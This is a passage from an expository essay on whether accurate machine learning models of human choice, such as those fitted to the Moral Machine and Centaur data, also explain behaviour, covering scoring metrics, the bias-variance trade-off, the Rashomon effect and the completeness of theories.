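# Predicting human behaviour without explaining it: what accurate machine learning models do and do not tell us

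## Predicting behaviour and explaining it

Psychologists and economists have long built theories of human choice, which they have mostly tested on tens or hundreds of people. Researchers can now also train machine learning models on millions of recorded choices. These programs adjust their internal numbers to fit the examples, and they often predict people's choices better than the theories do. It is much less clear that they help anyone understand why people make those choices.

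A good theory both predicts behaviour and explains it. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, give the example of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. The theory's formulas predict which of two lotteries people are more likely to pick. It also offers reasons for their choices: people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, they overestimate the chance of rare events, and a reference point may affect how good an outcome looks to them.

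Much of the recent argument is about two cases. The Moral Machine is an online game that asked players whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when someone dies either way. It collected roughly forty million decisions from players in over two hundred countries. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) called it the largest public dataset on human moral judgement. Centaur is a large language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues adapted in 2025 to predict what participants in psychology experiments do next. Its training data contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026).

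### Four questions about a choice

A shop can use its receipts to predict a customer's next purchase from the last one reasonably well. Someone who buys taco shells is likely to buy taco seasoning, and someone who buys baby formula is likely to buy diapers. Ruiz, Athey and Blei (2017), in *SHOPPER*, fitted a model that makes such predictions to 570,878 baskets from a large grocery store, and they use diapers and formula to show what the predictions leave out. Parents often buy the two together because they have a baby, but they want diapers just as much when the shop runs out of formula. There is therefore no reason to expect a rise in the price of formula to reduce diaper sales, whereas a rise in the price of taco shells probably would reduce sales of seasoning. Counting which items are bought together does not distinguish these two cases.

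Athey (2019) gives an example about hotels in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*. Hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so a rival chain could use posted prices to estimate occupancy. But this doesn't mean that a hotel would fill more rooms by raising all its prices by five per cent.

So a record of choices invites at least four different questions:

- What will people choose, if conditions stay as they were?
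- What would they choose if something changed, such as a price, a rule or the wording of the options?
- Why do they choose it?
- What ought to be done?

Some decisions require only a prediction of what will happen if conditions stay the same. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella with one who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A good forecast is enough to decide about the umbrella. The rain dance is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain, and even an accurate forecast can't show whether it does.

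Knowing what effect a change would have doesn't explain why people respond as they do. A shop could run a price experiment, learn exactly how many fewer taco shells it sells at the higher price, and still not know whether customers had compared prices, remembered last week's price or run out of money. Records of choices can inform decisions about what ought to be done, but they aren't enough to settle them. In one Moral Machine dilemma, with a man on one side of the road and a boy on the other, about 89 per cent of players saved the boy, but whoever programs a car still has to decide whether it should take age into account.

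### Scoring a prediction

Researchers who fit a model to choices normally fit it to one part of the data, the training data, and test it on the rest, the held-out data. They do this because a sufficiently flexible model can fit the quirks of the examples it trained on and do badly on new ones. Agrawal and colleagues, for instance, used the 12,478,340 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit the pedestrians on one side of the road or the other. They trained their models on 80 per cent of these decisions and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent.

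The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out choices in which the person took the option the model rated more probable. Accuracy ignores how sure the model was, so when the person chooses "left", a model that gave it a probability of 0.51 gets the same credit as one that gave it 0.95.

Negative log-likelihood corrects for this. It is the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. A choice given probability 0.8 scores 0.22, and one given 0.5, the equivalent of a coin flip between two options, scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily, so an actual choice given only 0.05 scores 3.0. Researchers usually average the scores over all the held-out choices. When Oh and Gobet trained a small language model on Centaur's data, its average on a set of 38 tasks fell from 0.731 to 0.528. This means that the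 geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices rose from about 48 per cent to about 59 per cent.

Two other measures are common. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks decisions. If you pick at random one decision where the player saved the left side and one where the player saved the right, AUC is the chance that the model gave "left" a higher probability in the first. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is twice the total negative log-likelihood plus twice the number of parameters the researcher had to estimate, so each extra parameter adds a small penalty. Lower is better here too. With millions of choices, the penalty is negligible compared with the likelihood term.

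All of these scores measure prediction under unchanged conditions. Athey notes that the standard method assumes the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, which a random split roughly guarantees. The grocery data give some idea of what a test under that assumption can miss. Ruiz and colleagues compared versions of their model with and without price. Over all purchases in the last two months of data, adding price to a version that already included customer preferences, seasons and links between items improved the average score by only 0.006. On purchases where the price was more than 15 per cent away from its monthly average, the improvement was 0.19, which means the model gave the items people bought about a fifth more probability. A researcher using only the ordinary test could easily have dropped price from the model. The store set those unusual prices for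 its own reasons, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, and Ruiz and colleagues call it only suggestive of what would happen under a price intervention.

### Choice models and neural networks

The workhorse among interpretable models of choice is the choice model, which psychology and economics share. It gives each option a value and turns the difference in values into a probability. In the version Agrawal and colleagues used for the Moral Machine, the value of a side of the road is the sum of the utilities of the characters standing there:

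v_side = Σ u_i × l_i

Here u_i is the utility of character type i (there are twenty types, among them man, girl and dog) and l_i is 1 if that character is on the side and 0 if not. The probability that a player saves the left side is then

P(left) = e^vL / (e^vL + e^vR)

Suppose, for illustration, that a man has a utility of 1.0, a cat 0.2 and a girl 1.4. With the man and the cat on the left and the girl on the right, the totals are 1.2 and 1.4, and the model predicts that 45 per cent of players will save those on the left. If the totals were equal, it would predict 50 per cent. In practice, logistic regression, a standard statistical procedure, finds the utilities that best fit the training data.

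Moral rules are also added as terms in the sum. Agrawal and colleagues added one penalty for sides that the car must swerve to save and another for pedestrians who cross illegally. If the swerving penalty were 0.5 and applied to the left side in the invented example, that side's value would drop to 0.7 and the prediction to 33 per cent. The grocery model uses the same basic formula. Its denominator includes every item not yet in the basket, and price is one of the things that lower an item's value. The model can therefore predict the effect of a price rise by recomputing the values and probabilities at the new price. Whether that prediction is right depends on whether the price term captures the effect of price or only something that tends to accompany it.

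A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds them up, applies a simple rule (in this case, replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the negative log-likelihood. The network Agrawal and colleagues chose had 42 inputs describing the dilemma and three layers of 32 units, giving it about 3,500 weights, compared with 22 quantities in their fullest choice model. It can learn combinations that researchers did not specify, for example that crossing illegally matters less when the other side holds only a pet. But a researcher could not label any single weight "the value of a girl" or "the penalty for swerving".

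On the held-out Moral Machine decisions, the models came out like this:

| Model | What it allows | Accuracy | AUC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Weight | every character counts the same | 0.571 | 0.616 | 1.301 |
| Animals vs. People | one value for humans, one for animals | 0.630 | 0.702 | 1.234 |
| Utilitarian | a separate value for each character | 0.732 | 0.780 | 1.146 |
| Expanded | the same, plus the two moral rules | 0.763 | 0.826 | 1.046 |
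| Neural network | any pattern in the 42 inputs | 0.774 | 0.845 | 0.983 |

The AIC figures are so small because Agrawal and colleagues normalise them. The network performs best on every measure, though its accuracy is only about one percentage point higher than the Expanded model's.

Models built from psychological principles can predict behaviour better than more flexible ones. In October 2026, *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) introduced CORE, a model assembled from the established principles of associative memory, learning from prediction errors and context-dependent forgetting. It was fitted to about seven million choices from 137 experiments. CORE predicted held-out sessions better than Centaur, with a total negative log-likelihood of 262,572 against 389,151, and did better in 47 of 62 studies. Binz also led the work on Centaur. He and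 Schulz still describe fitting choices well as "a necessary but not sufficient requirement" for a model of human cognition.

### Three claims about a decision

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often make together about language models, each of which needs its own evidence.

Decision prediction is the claim that a model captures patterns in what people choose, and accurate predictions of held-out choices support it directly. Rationale generation is the claim that a model produces coherent and plausible accounts of choices. It is supported when readers or experts judge the accounts plausible, informative or in line with theory. Decision explanation is the claim that the account tracks what generated or shaped the decision. Wang's four-part standard for this claim requires evidence that ties the account to a stated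 target, such as a preference, a rule or a habit of attention, and that a merely plausible story would fail to produce.

A language model might predict which gambles people accept and attribute their choices to loss aversion. Its predictions may be accurate on held-out data, and its comments may be readable and psychologically literate. They may even suggest a hypothesis worth testing. But a system that first predicted the choice and then wrote a comment to match would do just as well at both prediction and rationales. To show that loss aversion was at work, a researcher would have to do something like shift the reference point, recast gains as losses, or offer gambles where loss aversion, general dislike of risk and simple comparison of expected values lead to different choices, and then check whether the explanation still holds.

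One reply is that this asks more of machines than of people, whose reports about their own motives are often unreliable. There is good evidence of that unreliability. In a well-known experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, the experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Wang accepts the parallel but argues that psychologists treat people's stated reasons as data that need checking, and that a language model's rationales should be treated the same way. This seems right, at least when the aim is science, though someone who only wants a readable summary of a choice pattern may not need as much checking.

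### What counts as an explanation

Wang deliberately leaves open what "explain" means, because philosophers disagree about it. Two of their answers matter most for models of behaviour.

The philosopher James Woodward's account ties explanation to causes, and causes to interventions. On this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C, one that affects E only through C, would change E or the probability of E. An explanation has to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. "Men who take the pill do not get pregnant" is an accurate prediction, but it doesn't explain why he isn't pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without the pills either.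 Causal claims on this view can also hold only within a certain range. A spring follows Hooke's law until someone stretches it too far, and a rule about how shoppers respond to price might likewise hold for small changes and fail for large ones.

The other answer is that explaining an outcome requires describing its mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they work together to produce the outcome. By this standard, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without explaining the recovery, because it leaves out what the drug does in the body. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs. Carl Craver regards even the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it did not specify how the channels in the cell membrane open and close. Others think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

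Oh and Gobet apply the mechanistic standard when they write that models like Centaur "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". Someone who follows Woodward would instead ask whether such a model still predicts correctly after an experimenter changes the task. A workable definition for the study of behaviour combines the two. An explanation is an account of what produces a behaviour, good enough that we can work out from it how the behaviour would change if its causes changed. A model that correctly predicted the effect of every price change in the shop would go a long way towards meeting this definition, though a mechanist would still want to know what happens in the shopper's head between seeing the price tag and reaching for the shelf.

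## Why the most accurate model can be the wrong explanation

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, mentions that sailors went on navigating by Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre of the universe, long after astronomers had shown that it was wrong. The sailors only needed to know where the stars would be, and they could work that out from Ptolemy's system. This example is awkward for the account of science that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim put forward in 1948, which equated explaining an event with predicting it. On that account, a researcher who had compared several models on held-out data could take the most accurate one as the best explanation available.

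### How a false model can predict better

Suppose a researcher wants to predict a number, such as what someone will bid at an auction, and scores each prediction by its squared error. Shmueli uses a standard result that splits the error to expect on a new case into three parts:

expected prediction error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even with the right model, since the same person may bid differently on two similar days. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, for instance by leaving out something that matters. Estimation variance is how much the predictions would vary if the researcher refitted the model to different samples. It exists because researchers estimate a model's parameters from limited data, and it tends to grow with the number of parameters.

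Suppose noise contributes 10 to the expected squared error of any model. The true model has no bias, but estimating its many parameters adds a variance of 4, for a total of 14. A simpler model that leaves out a real but minor influence has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, for a total of 13. The simpler model is better for someone who only needs forecasts, but its lower error doesn't show that the omitted influence has no effect on people.

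For linear regression, Shmueli lists the conditions that favour leaving out real influences:

- the data are very noisy
- the omitted influences are weak
- the variables are highly correlated with one another
- the sample is small, or the omitted variables hardly vary within it

A single inequality covers all four. Leaving out q variables improves prediction when

q × σ² > S

where σ² is the noise variance and S is the variation in the outcome, added up over the whole sample, that only the omitted variables can account for. Take one omitted variable and a noise variance of 10. If the variable accounts for 0.05 per person, S is 5 in a sample of 100 people, and the researcher will predict better without it. In a sample of 1,000 people S is 50, and the researcher will predict better with it. The variable has the same effect on people in both samples. An experiment with fifty participants and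 noisy choices can easily fall on the wrong side of this line.

The exact split holds for squared error. The arithmetic differs for scores such as negative log-likelihood, but there is still a trade-off between a model's realism and the error from estimating its parameters.

### What large samples change

More data mainly reduces the estimation variance, which falls to about a tenth with ten times as many observations. The true model's expected error then drops to 10.4 and the simpler model's only to 11.2. The argument for a false but simple model is much weaker at the scale of the Moral Machine, because Agrawal and colleagues had almost three thousand training decisions for every weight in their network. Flexible models usually predict better with that much data, although the amount they need varies from task to task.

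A flexible model can predict best and still be of little use as an explanation. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), which urged statisticians to take machine learning seriously, compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest takes a vote among many trees. On one data set of letters, a single tree got 12.4 per cent of the test cases wrong and a forest 3.4 per cent. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how a hundred trees produce a vote. The Moral Machine network has much the same problem, because nobody can label its weights one by one.

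Flexible models can also contain structure that the real system lacks. In 2020 the neuroscientists Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel fitted flexible models to data they had generated from a system whose workings they knew. According to the magazine Nautilus, some of the models that predicted the data best were the least like the system that produced it.

More data also does not help when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the cause. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, even though the right cues were visible in the images. A model of behaviour can similarly rely on the wrong input even when the true cause is among its inputs.

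Suppose hunger makes shoppers buy snacks. A shop asks customers to rate their hunger and also records how long they linger at the hot-food counter. Lingering doesn't affect whether they buy snacks, but it measures hunger with a quarter of the ratings' error variance. If the two errors are independent, the regression that best predicts snack purchases gives lingering four times as much weight as the ratings. A larger sample only makes the estimate of that ratio more precise. A manager who read the weights as causes would wrongly expect hurrying people past the counter to reduce snack sales. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, makes the general point that a variable can look important only because researchers measured it with less error than others.

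Researchers who want explanations sometimes leave out good predictors on purpose. In an example Shmueli describes, Lucking-Reiley and colleagues studied 461 coin auctions on eBay to find out what affects the final price. They left out the number of bids because the bidders' own choices determine it, even though it probably affects the price. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction would want to know how many bids there had been.

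### Models that fit equally well and disagree

Another problem is that many models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named it after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but give very different accounts of what happened. A researcher looking for the best five-variable regression from a set of thirty variables has about 140,000 to choose from, and usually many of them have an error within one per cent of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Breiman also trained a small neural network a hundred times on the same data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

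Theories of choice can disagree in the same way. Suppose a person refuses a coin flip that would win them 110 or lose them 100. One explanation is loss aversion. If losses count double, the flip is worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −45, which is less than the 0 they get by refusing.

Another explanation is that the person cares only about their total wealth, and each extra unit of it matters less to them than the one before. A utility function with this property is

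u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.002x)

where x is the change in wealth. (With this particular function, the wealth a person starts with makes no difference to which option they prefer.) Winning 110 has a utility of 0.197 and losing 100 has a utility of −0.221, so the flip is worth about −0.012 and the person refuses again.

Researchers usually multiply these values by a sensitivity parameter, which they estimate from the data, before turning them into probabilities. If a quarter of people accept the flip, both models can match that figure exactly. They then have the same negative log-likelihood, 0.56 per choice, and more answers to the same question would not distinguish between them.

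The two explanations predict different choices when people are offered either a sure 100 or a coin flip for 210 or nothing. No outcome is a loss, so the loss-averse person compares the flip's average of 105 with the sure 100 and takes the flip. In terms of total wealth, this is the original choice with 100 added to every outcome. The curved utility is 0.171 for the flip and 0.181 for the sure 100, so a person with that utility still refuses the flip.

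| | Loss aversion | Curved utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original flip: value compared with refusing | −45 | −0.012 |
| Original flip: share predicted to accept | 25% | 25% |
| Reframed flip: value compared with the sure 100 | +5 | −0.010 |
| Reframed flip: share predicted to accept | 53% | 29% |

Asking a hundred people the second question would probably be enough to tell these two models apart. But someone who already thinks of the sure 100 as theirs will see ending up with nothing as a loss of 100, and loss aversion then predicts a refusal here too, with the same value of −45. Supporters of loss aversion therefore have to say where people's reference point lies before seeing the answers, because if they can choose it afterwards, their theory is compatible with either result.

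Roberts and Pashler examined this kind of freedom in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), which asks what a theory with adjustable parameters gains by fitting data. They argued that readers can't tell without knowing how many possible results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how likely those results were in the first place. They knew of no theory that had led to demonstrable progress through good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe proposed six counterexamples, including Kepler's theory. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three examples from outside psychology showed good practice, because it was clear which data would have contradicted those theories, and that the three from psychology had various flaws.

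Testing on held-out data answers part of this criticism, but it would not help with the coin flip, because the held-out people answered the same question as everyone else. There is also a formal proof that nobody can recover people's preferences from their behaviour without assuming something about how they choose.

### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Researchers commit what Del Giudice calls the "prediction-explanation fallacy" when they use a model optimised for prediction to explain something, without considering the trade-offs between prediction and explanation. Most of his examples come from neuroscience.

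Classifiers can tell male from female brains by their anatomy with over 90 per cent accuracy, though this typically falls to 60–70 per cent once researchers control for total brain volume. In 2019 Luo and colleagues reached 97 per cent and used the classifier's weights to locate the main differences, mostly in the frontal and limbic lobes. But their method assumes that only a few features matter, so it would tend to produce a short list of regions even if the real differences were spread across the brain. The list may still be right, as Del Giudice acknowledges, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that it is.

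It is also a fallacy to infer that there is no stable underlying pattern because models rely on different features. Eliot and colleagues reviewed about a dozen such studies in 2021 and found that the most important features differed between them. They took this as a challenge to the idea that a discrete set of features captures the core differences between male and female brains. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues drew a similar conclusion after training five classifiers on the same brain data. The classifiers were about equally accurate (86–90 per cent before correcting for brain volume) but relied on different regions. When many features carry overlapping information, though, equally accurate models would be expected to rely on different ones, whether or not the underlying differences are stable. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues later acknowledged the problem and revised part of their analysis.

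Research on emotion contains both mistakes. Some studies did not clearly distinguish the brain areas that best predicted which emotion a person was feeling from the "neural signature" of that emotion. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose theory implies that emotions have no such signatures, wrote that perhaps the strongest evidence for the theory was that the predictive patterns differed from one study to the next. Del Giudice doesn't take a side on the theory, but argues that this variability can't support it.

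One remedy is to look at a set of accurate models instead of only the best one. Fisher and colleagues, for instance, measure how much a variable's importance ranges across all the models that predict about equally well. A variable that matters in all of them is a better candidate for an explanation than one that matters only in the best one. It could still be a correlate, like lingering at the hot-food counter, and Del Giudice accepts that only explicit reasoning about causes can deal with that problem.

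The philosopher M. Chirimuuta makes a parallel argument in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020). Neuroscientists once used simple formulas, many of them roughly linear, to describe how a neuron in the visual system responds to light. Anyone can see from such a formula, without calculating anything, that more light in the region that excites the neuron will produce a stronger response. Artificial neural networks now predict these responses much more accurately, but the function they learn is spread across their connection weights, and nobody can simply write it down.

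Chirimuuta judges models by a criterion that the philosopher Henk de Regt took from physics: a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. De Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly. They said it would not count as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how it generates its predictions. The choice models of the Moral Machine meet the criterion, since you can see at once that adding a girl to the left side makes players more likely to save the left. To find out how the network responds to such a change, you generally have to run it.

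Del Giudice warns that a model optimised for prediction can misrepresent the world. Chirimuuta thinks a less faithful model may be the one that gives understanding, because understanding usually comes from idealisations rather than literally true descriptions. This is harder to accept because, as Chirimuuta notes, the simple formulas predicted well only in a limited range of artificial laboratory conditions, and the real computations appear to be complex and nonlinear. Someone who can reason easily with a simple formula may therefore understand the formula better than the neuron. Intelligibility also depends on what scientists know and can do, so a network that is opaque now may not stay opaque.

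### The case for putting prediction first

The traditional way of building explanations also has serious problems. *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (Yarkoni and Westfall, 2017) argues that psychology's near-total focus on explanation has filled much of the field with intricate theories that have little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. Psychologists usually judge a theory by how well it fits the same data they used to estimate its parameters. In one of the paper's examples, a regression with fifty participants and twenty weak predictors appears on average to account for 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome, but the same equation accounts for only 2 per cent when applied to new people.

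Flexible analysis makes this worse. Researchers may try two outcome measures and report the better one, or stop collecting data once the result looks good. Simmons and colleagues showed that even moderate flexibility could push the false-positive rate above 60 per cent. Yarkoni and Westfall regard it as another form of overfitting, in which the researcher rather than the algorithm fits the noise. If the result fails to appear in the next experiment, anyone who explained it was explaining noise.

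Yarkoni and Westfall agree that a false model can predict better than a true one, but they expect a research strategy that puts prediction first to lead to better explanations in the long run. They argue that psychologists usually can't know in advance whether there is a simple, true explanation to find, and that much of behaviour may be too complicated for any model a person could understand. In those areas, researchers would have to choose between complex models that predict well and elegant ones that don't.

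Breiman had made a similar case to statisticians. Conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and they may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly. One of his examples is a regression of university salaries on gender and 25 other variables. People accepted its significant gender coefficient as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had checked whether the model suited the data. The Rashomon problem also arises with simple models, including ordinary five-variable regressions. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

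This argument is persuasive when the gap in accuracy is large. If a tree gets 12.4 per cent of cases wrong and a forest gets 3.4 per cent wrong on the same inputs, the tree is easy to read but must be missing something. Shmueli also recommends using predictive models as benchmarks for theories, and found that researchers rarely did. Of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals, 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those tested the claims properly.

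Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, call prediction and explanation "complements, not substitutes". They point out that people use "understanding" to mean both the feeling of having made sense of something and successfully accounting for what happens, and that either can exist without the other. In one study of 50,000 mobile phone users, people were in their most-visited location about 70 per cent of the time in any given hour, so you could guess where someone is with about that accuracy without knowing why they go there. Conversely, people can often make sense of a hit song's success after the fact when nobody could have predicted it.

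They also warn against taking a claim of accuracy at face value. Using one month of Twitter data and a single model of how widely posts spread, they showed that a researcher could reasonably have called the predictions "extremely accurate" or reported that 60 per cent of the variance was unexplained. The conclusion depended on the measure and on which posts the researcher included.

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) classifies research by how much it focuses on estimating causal effects and how much on testing predictions of outcomes. It argues for more work that does both, such as predicting what people will do in conditions that nobody has yet observed.

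I think most of the dispute comes down to which new data a model has to predict.

Yarkoni and Westfall want models to succeed on new observations from the same population, and they are right that many psychological theories have never passed even that test. But the two accounts of the coin flip would pass it equally well. Only the reframed choice distinguishes them, and testing an explanation there still means predicting what people will choose. A poor predictive score can also mislead, because a real cause may have too small an effect to improve anyone's forecasts, as Shmueli's inequality implies.

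Accuracy and simplicity also conflict less than Breiman supposed. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that researchers can pursue causality, simplicity and accuracy together, without the limitations that worried Breiman. Del Giudice agrees that simple models often do about as well as black boxes when the variables are well defined and meaningful. The strongest recent evidence about behaviour is that CORE, a small model built on psychological principles, beat Centaur on held-out sessions. Another small model, built on different principles, might still predict the same sessions equally well. To find out, someone would have to build that model and then look for an experiment in which the two predict different choices.

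## Measuring how much of behaviour can be predicted

CORE's lead over Centaur shows which of the two predicts better, but not how much better a third model could do. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an accuracy of 55 per cent. That would be a striking success for predicting from past returns whether a share price will rise or fall, but very poor for predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets.

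### The noise ceiling

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and different people answer it differently. Suppose that 70 per cent of players save the left side in one Moral Machine dilemma and 90 per cent do so in another. A model whose only input is the dilemma can do no better than predict "left" for everyone. If equal numbers of players answer each dilemma, it will be right 80 per cent of the time, and no theory of moral judgement could raise that figure. The best score any model could reach given this variation in people's answers is called the noise ceiling.

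Negative log-likelihood also has a limit. In the 70 per cent dilemma, the lowest possible average is 0.61, which a model achieves by giving "left" a probability of exactly 0.7, and a more confident model would score worse.

The ceiling depends on the model's inputs. A model that also had each player's earlier answers could predict some of the disagreement between players, so its ceiling would be higher. The players' own inconsistency would still limit its accuracy.

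The most direct way to estimate a ceiling on how well behaviour can be predicted is a lookup table. For each question, the researcher records what people in the training data chose and predicts the same for everyone else. With enough answers to every question, no model with the same inputs can do noticeably better. When there are too few answers per question, researchers can use a flexible model such as a neural network, which also learns from similar questions. Its score on held-out data is only a lower bound on the ceiling, because a better network might score higher. *As good as it gets?* proposes another method, which assumes that any model must make similar predictions for two nearly identical cases. If the cases turn out differently, the model must be wrong about at least one.

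### The Moral Machine data

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the data from Moral Machine, an online game, in 2018. Anyone who visited the website could play, so the players are not a representative sample of their countries. The game gave each player thirteen dilemmas. In some, a self-driving car must kill either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. In others, an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

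The designers built the groups from twenty types of character, including a man, a girl, a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. They varied nine factors: whether the car has to swerve, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, how many lives are at stake, whether they are humans or pets, their sex, age, fitness and social status, and whether they are crossing legally. The combinations produced millions of dilemmas.

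The preliminary study described earlier covered about 12.5 million judgements on empty cars. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020, is the fuller analysis. It uses 15,226,477 judgements, and its scores differ from the earlier ones by about a percentage point. Its choice models also include the number of characters, so three girls add three times the utility of one.

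Agrawal and colleagues split the data by dilemma, putting all the judgements on a given dilemma into either the training set, which held about 80 per cent of the data, or the test set. The models therefore had to predict choices in dilemmas that were not in the training set, which is harder than predicting how new players will answer dilemmas that were.

| Model | What it uses | Accuracy | AUC | AIC |
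|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | only the two rules, on swerving and on illegal crossing | 0.630 | 0.631 | 1.303 |
| Utilitarian | only the characters | 0.719 | 0.779 | 1.161 |
| Hybrid | the characters and the two rules | 0.756 | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| Neural network | any pattern in the 42 inputs | 0.768 | 0.833 | 0.999 |
| Lookup table (not held out) | the players' actual choices in each dilemma | 0.804 | 0.890 | – |

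The Hybrid model has the same form as the Expanded model of the preliminary study, with 22 parameters.

### How much data the network needs

On samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, the choice models predicted better than the network. Their scores hardly changed as the samples grew, while the network started badly and kept improving. In the preliminary study, Agrawal and colleagues found that the network overtook the choice models only past roughly 100,000 judgements. A psychologist who compared the two on a few thousand judgements would have found that the choice models predicted better, and might have concluded that there was nothing more to find.

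AIC is no longer useful with this much data. Its total penalty for the network's weights is about 7,000. That is 7 per judgement over 1,000 judgements, which would rule the network out, but only 0.07 over 100,000 and 0.0006 over 12 million. The network's lead over the Hybrid model is 0.053 per judgement, so at 12 million judgements the penalty is negligible. AIC then favours whichever model fits more closely, even if the improvement is trivial, and it does not measure how much improvement is still possible. Significance tests have a similar problem, because with millions of judgements even tiny effects are statistically significant.

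### Where the ceiling lies

The lookup table's 80.4 per cent is too high to be the ceiling, because Agrawal and colleagues scored it on the same judgements they built it from. They could not have tested it the way they tested the other models, since a table has no entry for a dilemma missing from its training data.

This effect can be large when a dilemma has few judgements. If players chose at random, no model could beat 50 per cent, but a table scored on its own data would be right 100 per cent of the time on dilemmas with one judgement, and on average 75 per cent of the time on those with two and 54 per cent on those with a hundred. Forty million decisions spread over millions of dilemmas is at most about twenty per dilemma on average, so some of the table's advantage over the network must be memorised noise.

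The network's 76.8 per cent probably underestimates the ceiling, since a better model might find patterns it missed. So the true ceiling for models given only the dilemma should lie between the two figures.

### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, turn this comparison into a single number. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

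completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an error on held-out data. E_naive is the error of a crude baseline such as guessing at random, E_model is the theory's error, and E_best is the lowest error that any model with the same inputs could achieve. A theory that only matches the baseline scores 0, and one that reaches the lowest achievable error scores 1.

The Moral Machine figures can be put into this formula, with error as one minus accuracy and a coin flip, with an error of 0.5, as the baseline. The Hybrid model's error is 0.244. If the network's error of 0.232 stands for the best possible, the Hybrid model's completeness is

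(0.5 − 0.244) / (0.5 − 0.232) = 0.256 / 0.268 ≈ 96%

With the lookup table's error of 0.196 it is

0.256 / (0.5 − 0.196) = 0.256 / 0.304 ≈ 84%

The two calculations use the same Hybrid model and differ only in their estimate of what was achievable. Using the network makes the model look too good if the network failed to capture some predictable behaviour, and using the table makes it look too bad because the table includes noise. The Utilitarian model, which leaves out the two rules, scores 82 per cent against the network and 72 per cent against the table.

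Completeness also depends on the choice of score. The normalised AIC appears to be about twice the average negative log-likelihood, so a coin flip would score 1.386. Measured against the network, the Hybrid model is 86 per cent complete on normalised AIC and 96 per cent complete on accuracy. The two models therefore usually agree on which side most players will save, but the network better estimates how many players will save it.

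### What a high or low score can hide

Fudenberg and colleagues calculated completeness for theories of three kinds of behaviour. They chose experiments with many answers to each question, so they could test their lookup tables on held-out data.

In one experiment, 179 students in Zurich stated the lowest sure payment they would prefer to each of fifty lotteries. The theory tested was cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory.

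In another case, people chose one of three actions in a game they had not played before. The theory assumes that some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of these less sophisticated players. The researchers selected three sets of games. In set A, no action was always worse than another. In set B, some outcomes were much better for the players jointly than those the theory predicts. In set C, one action was clearly the best reply to random play.

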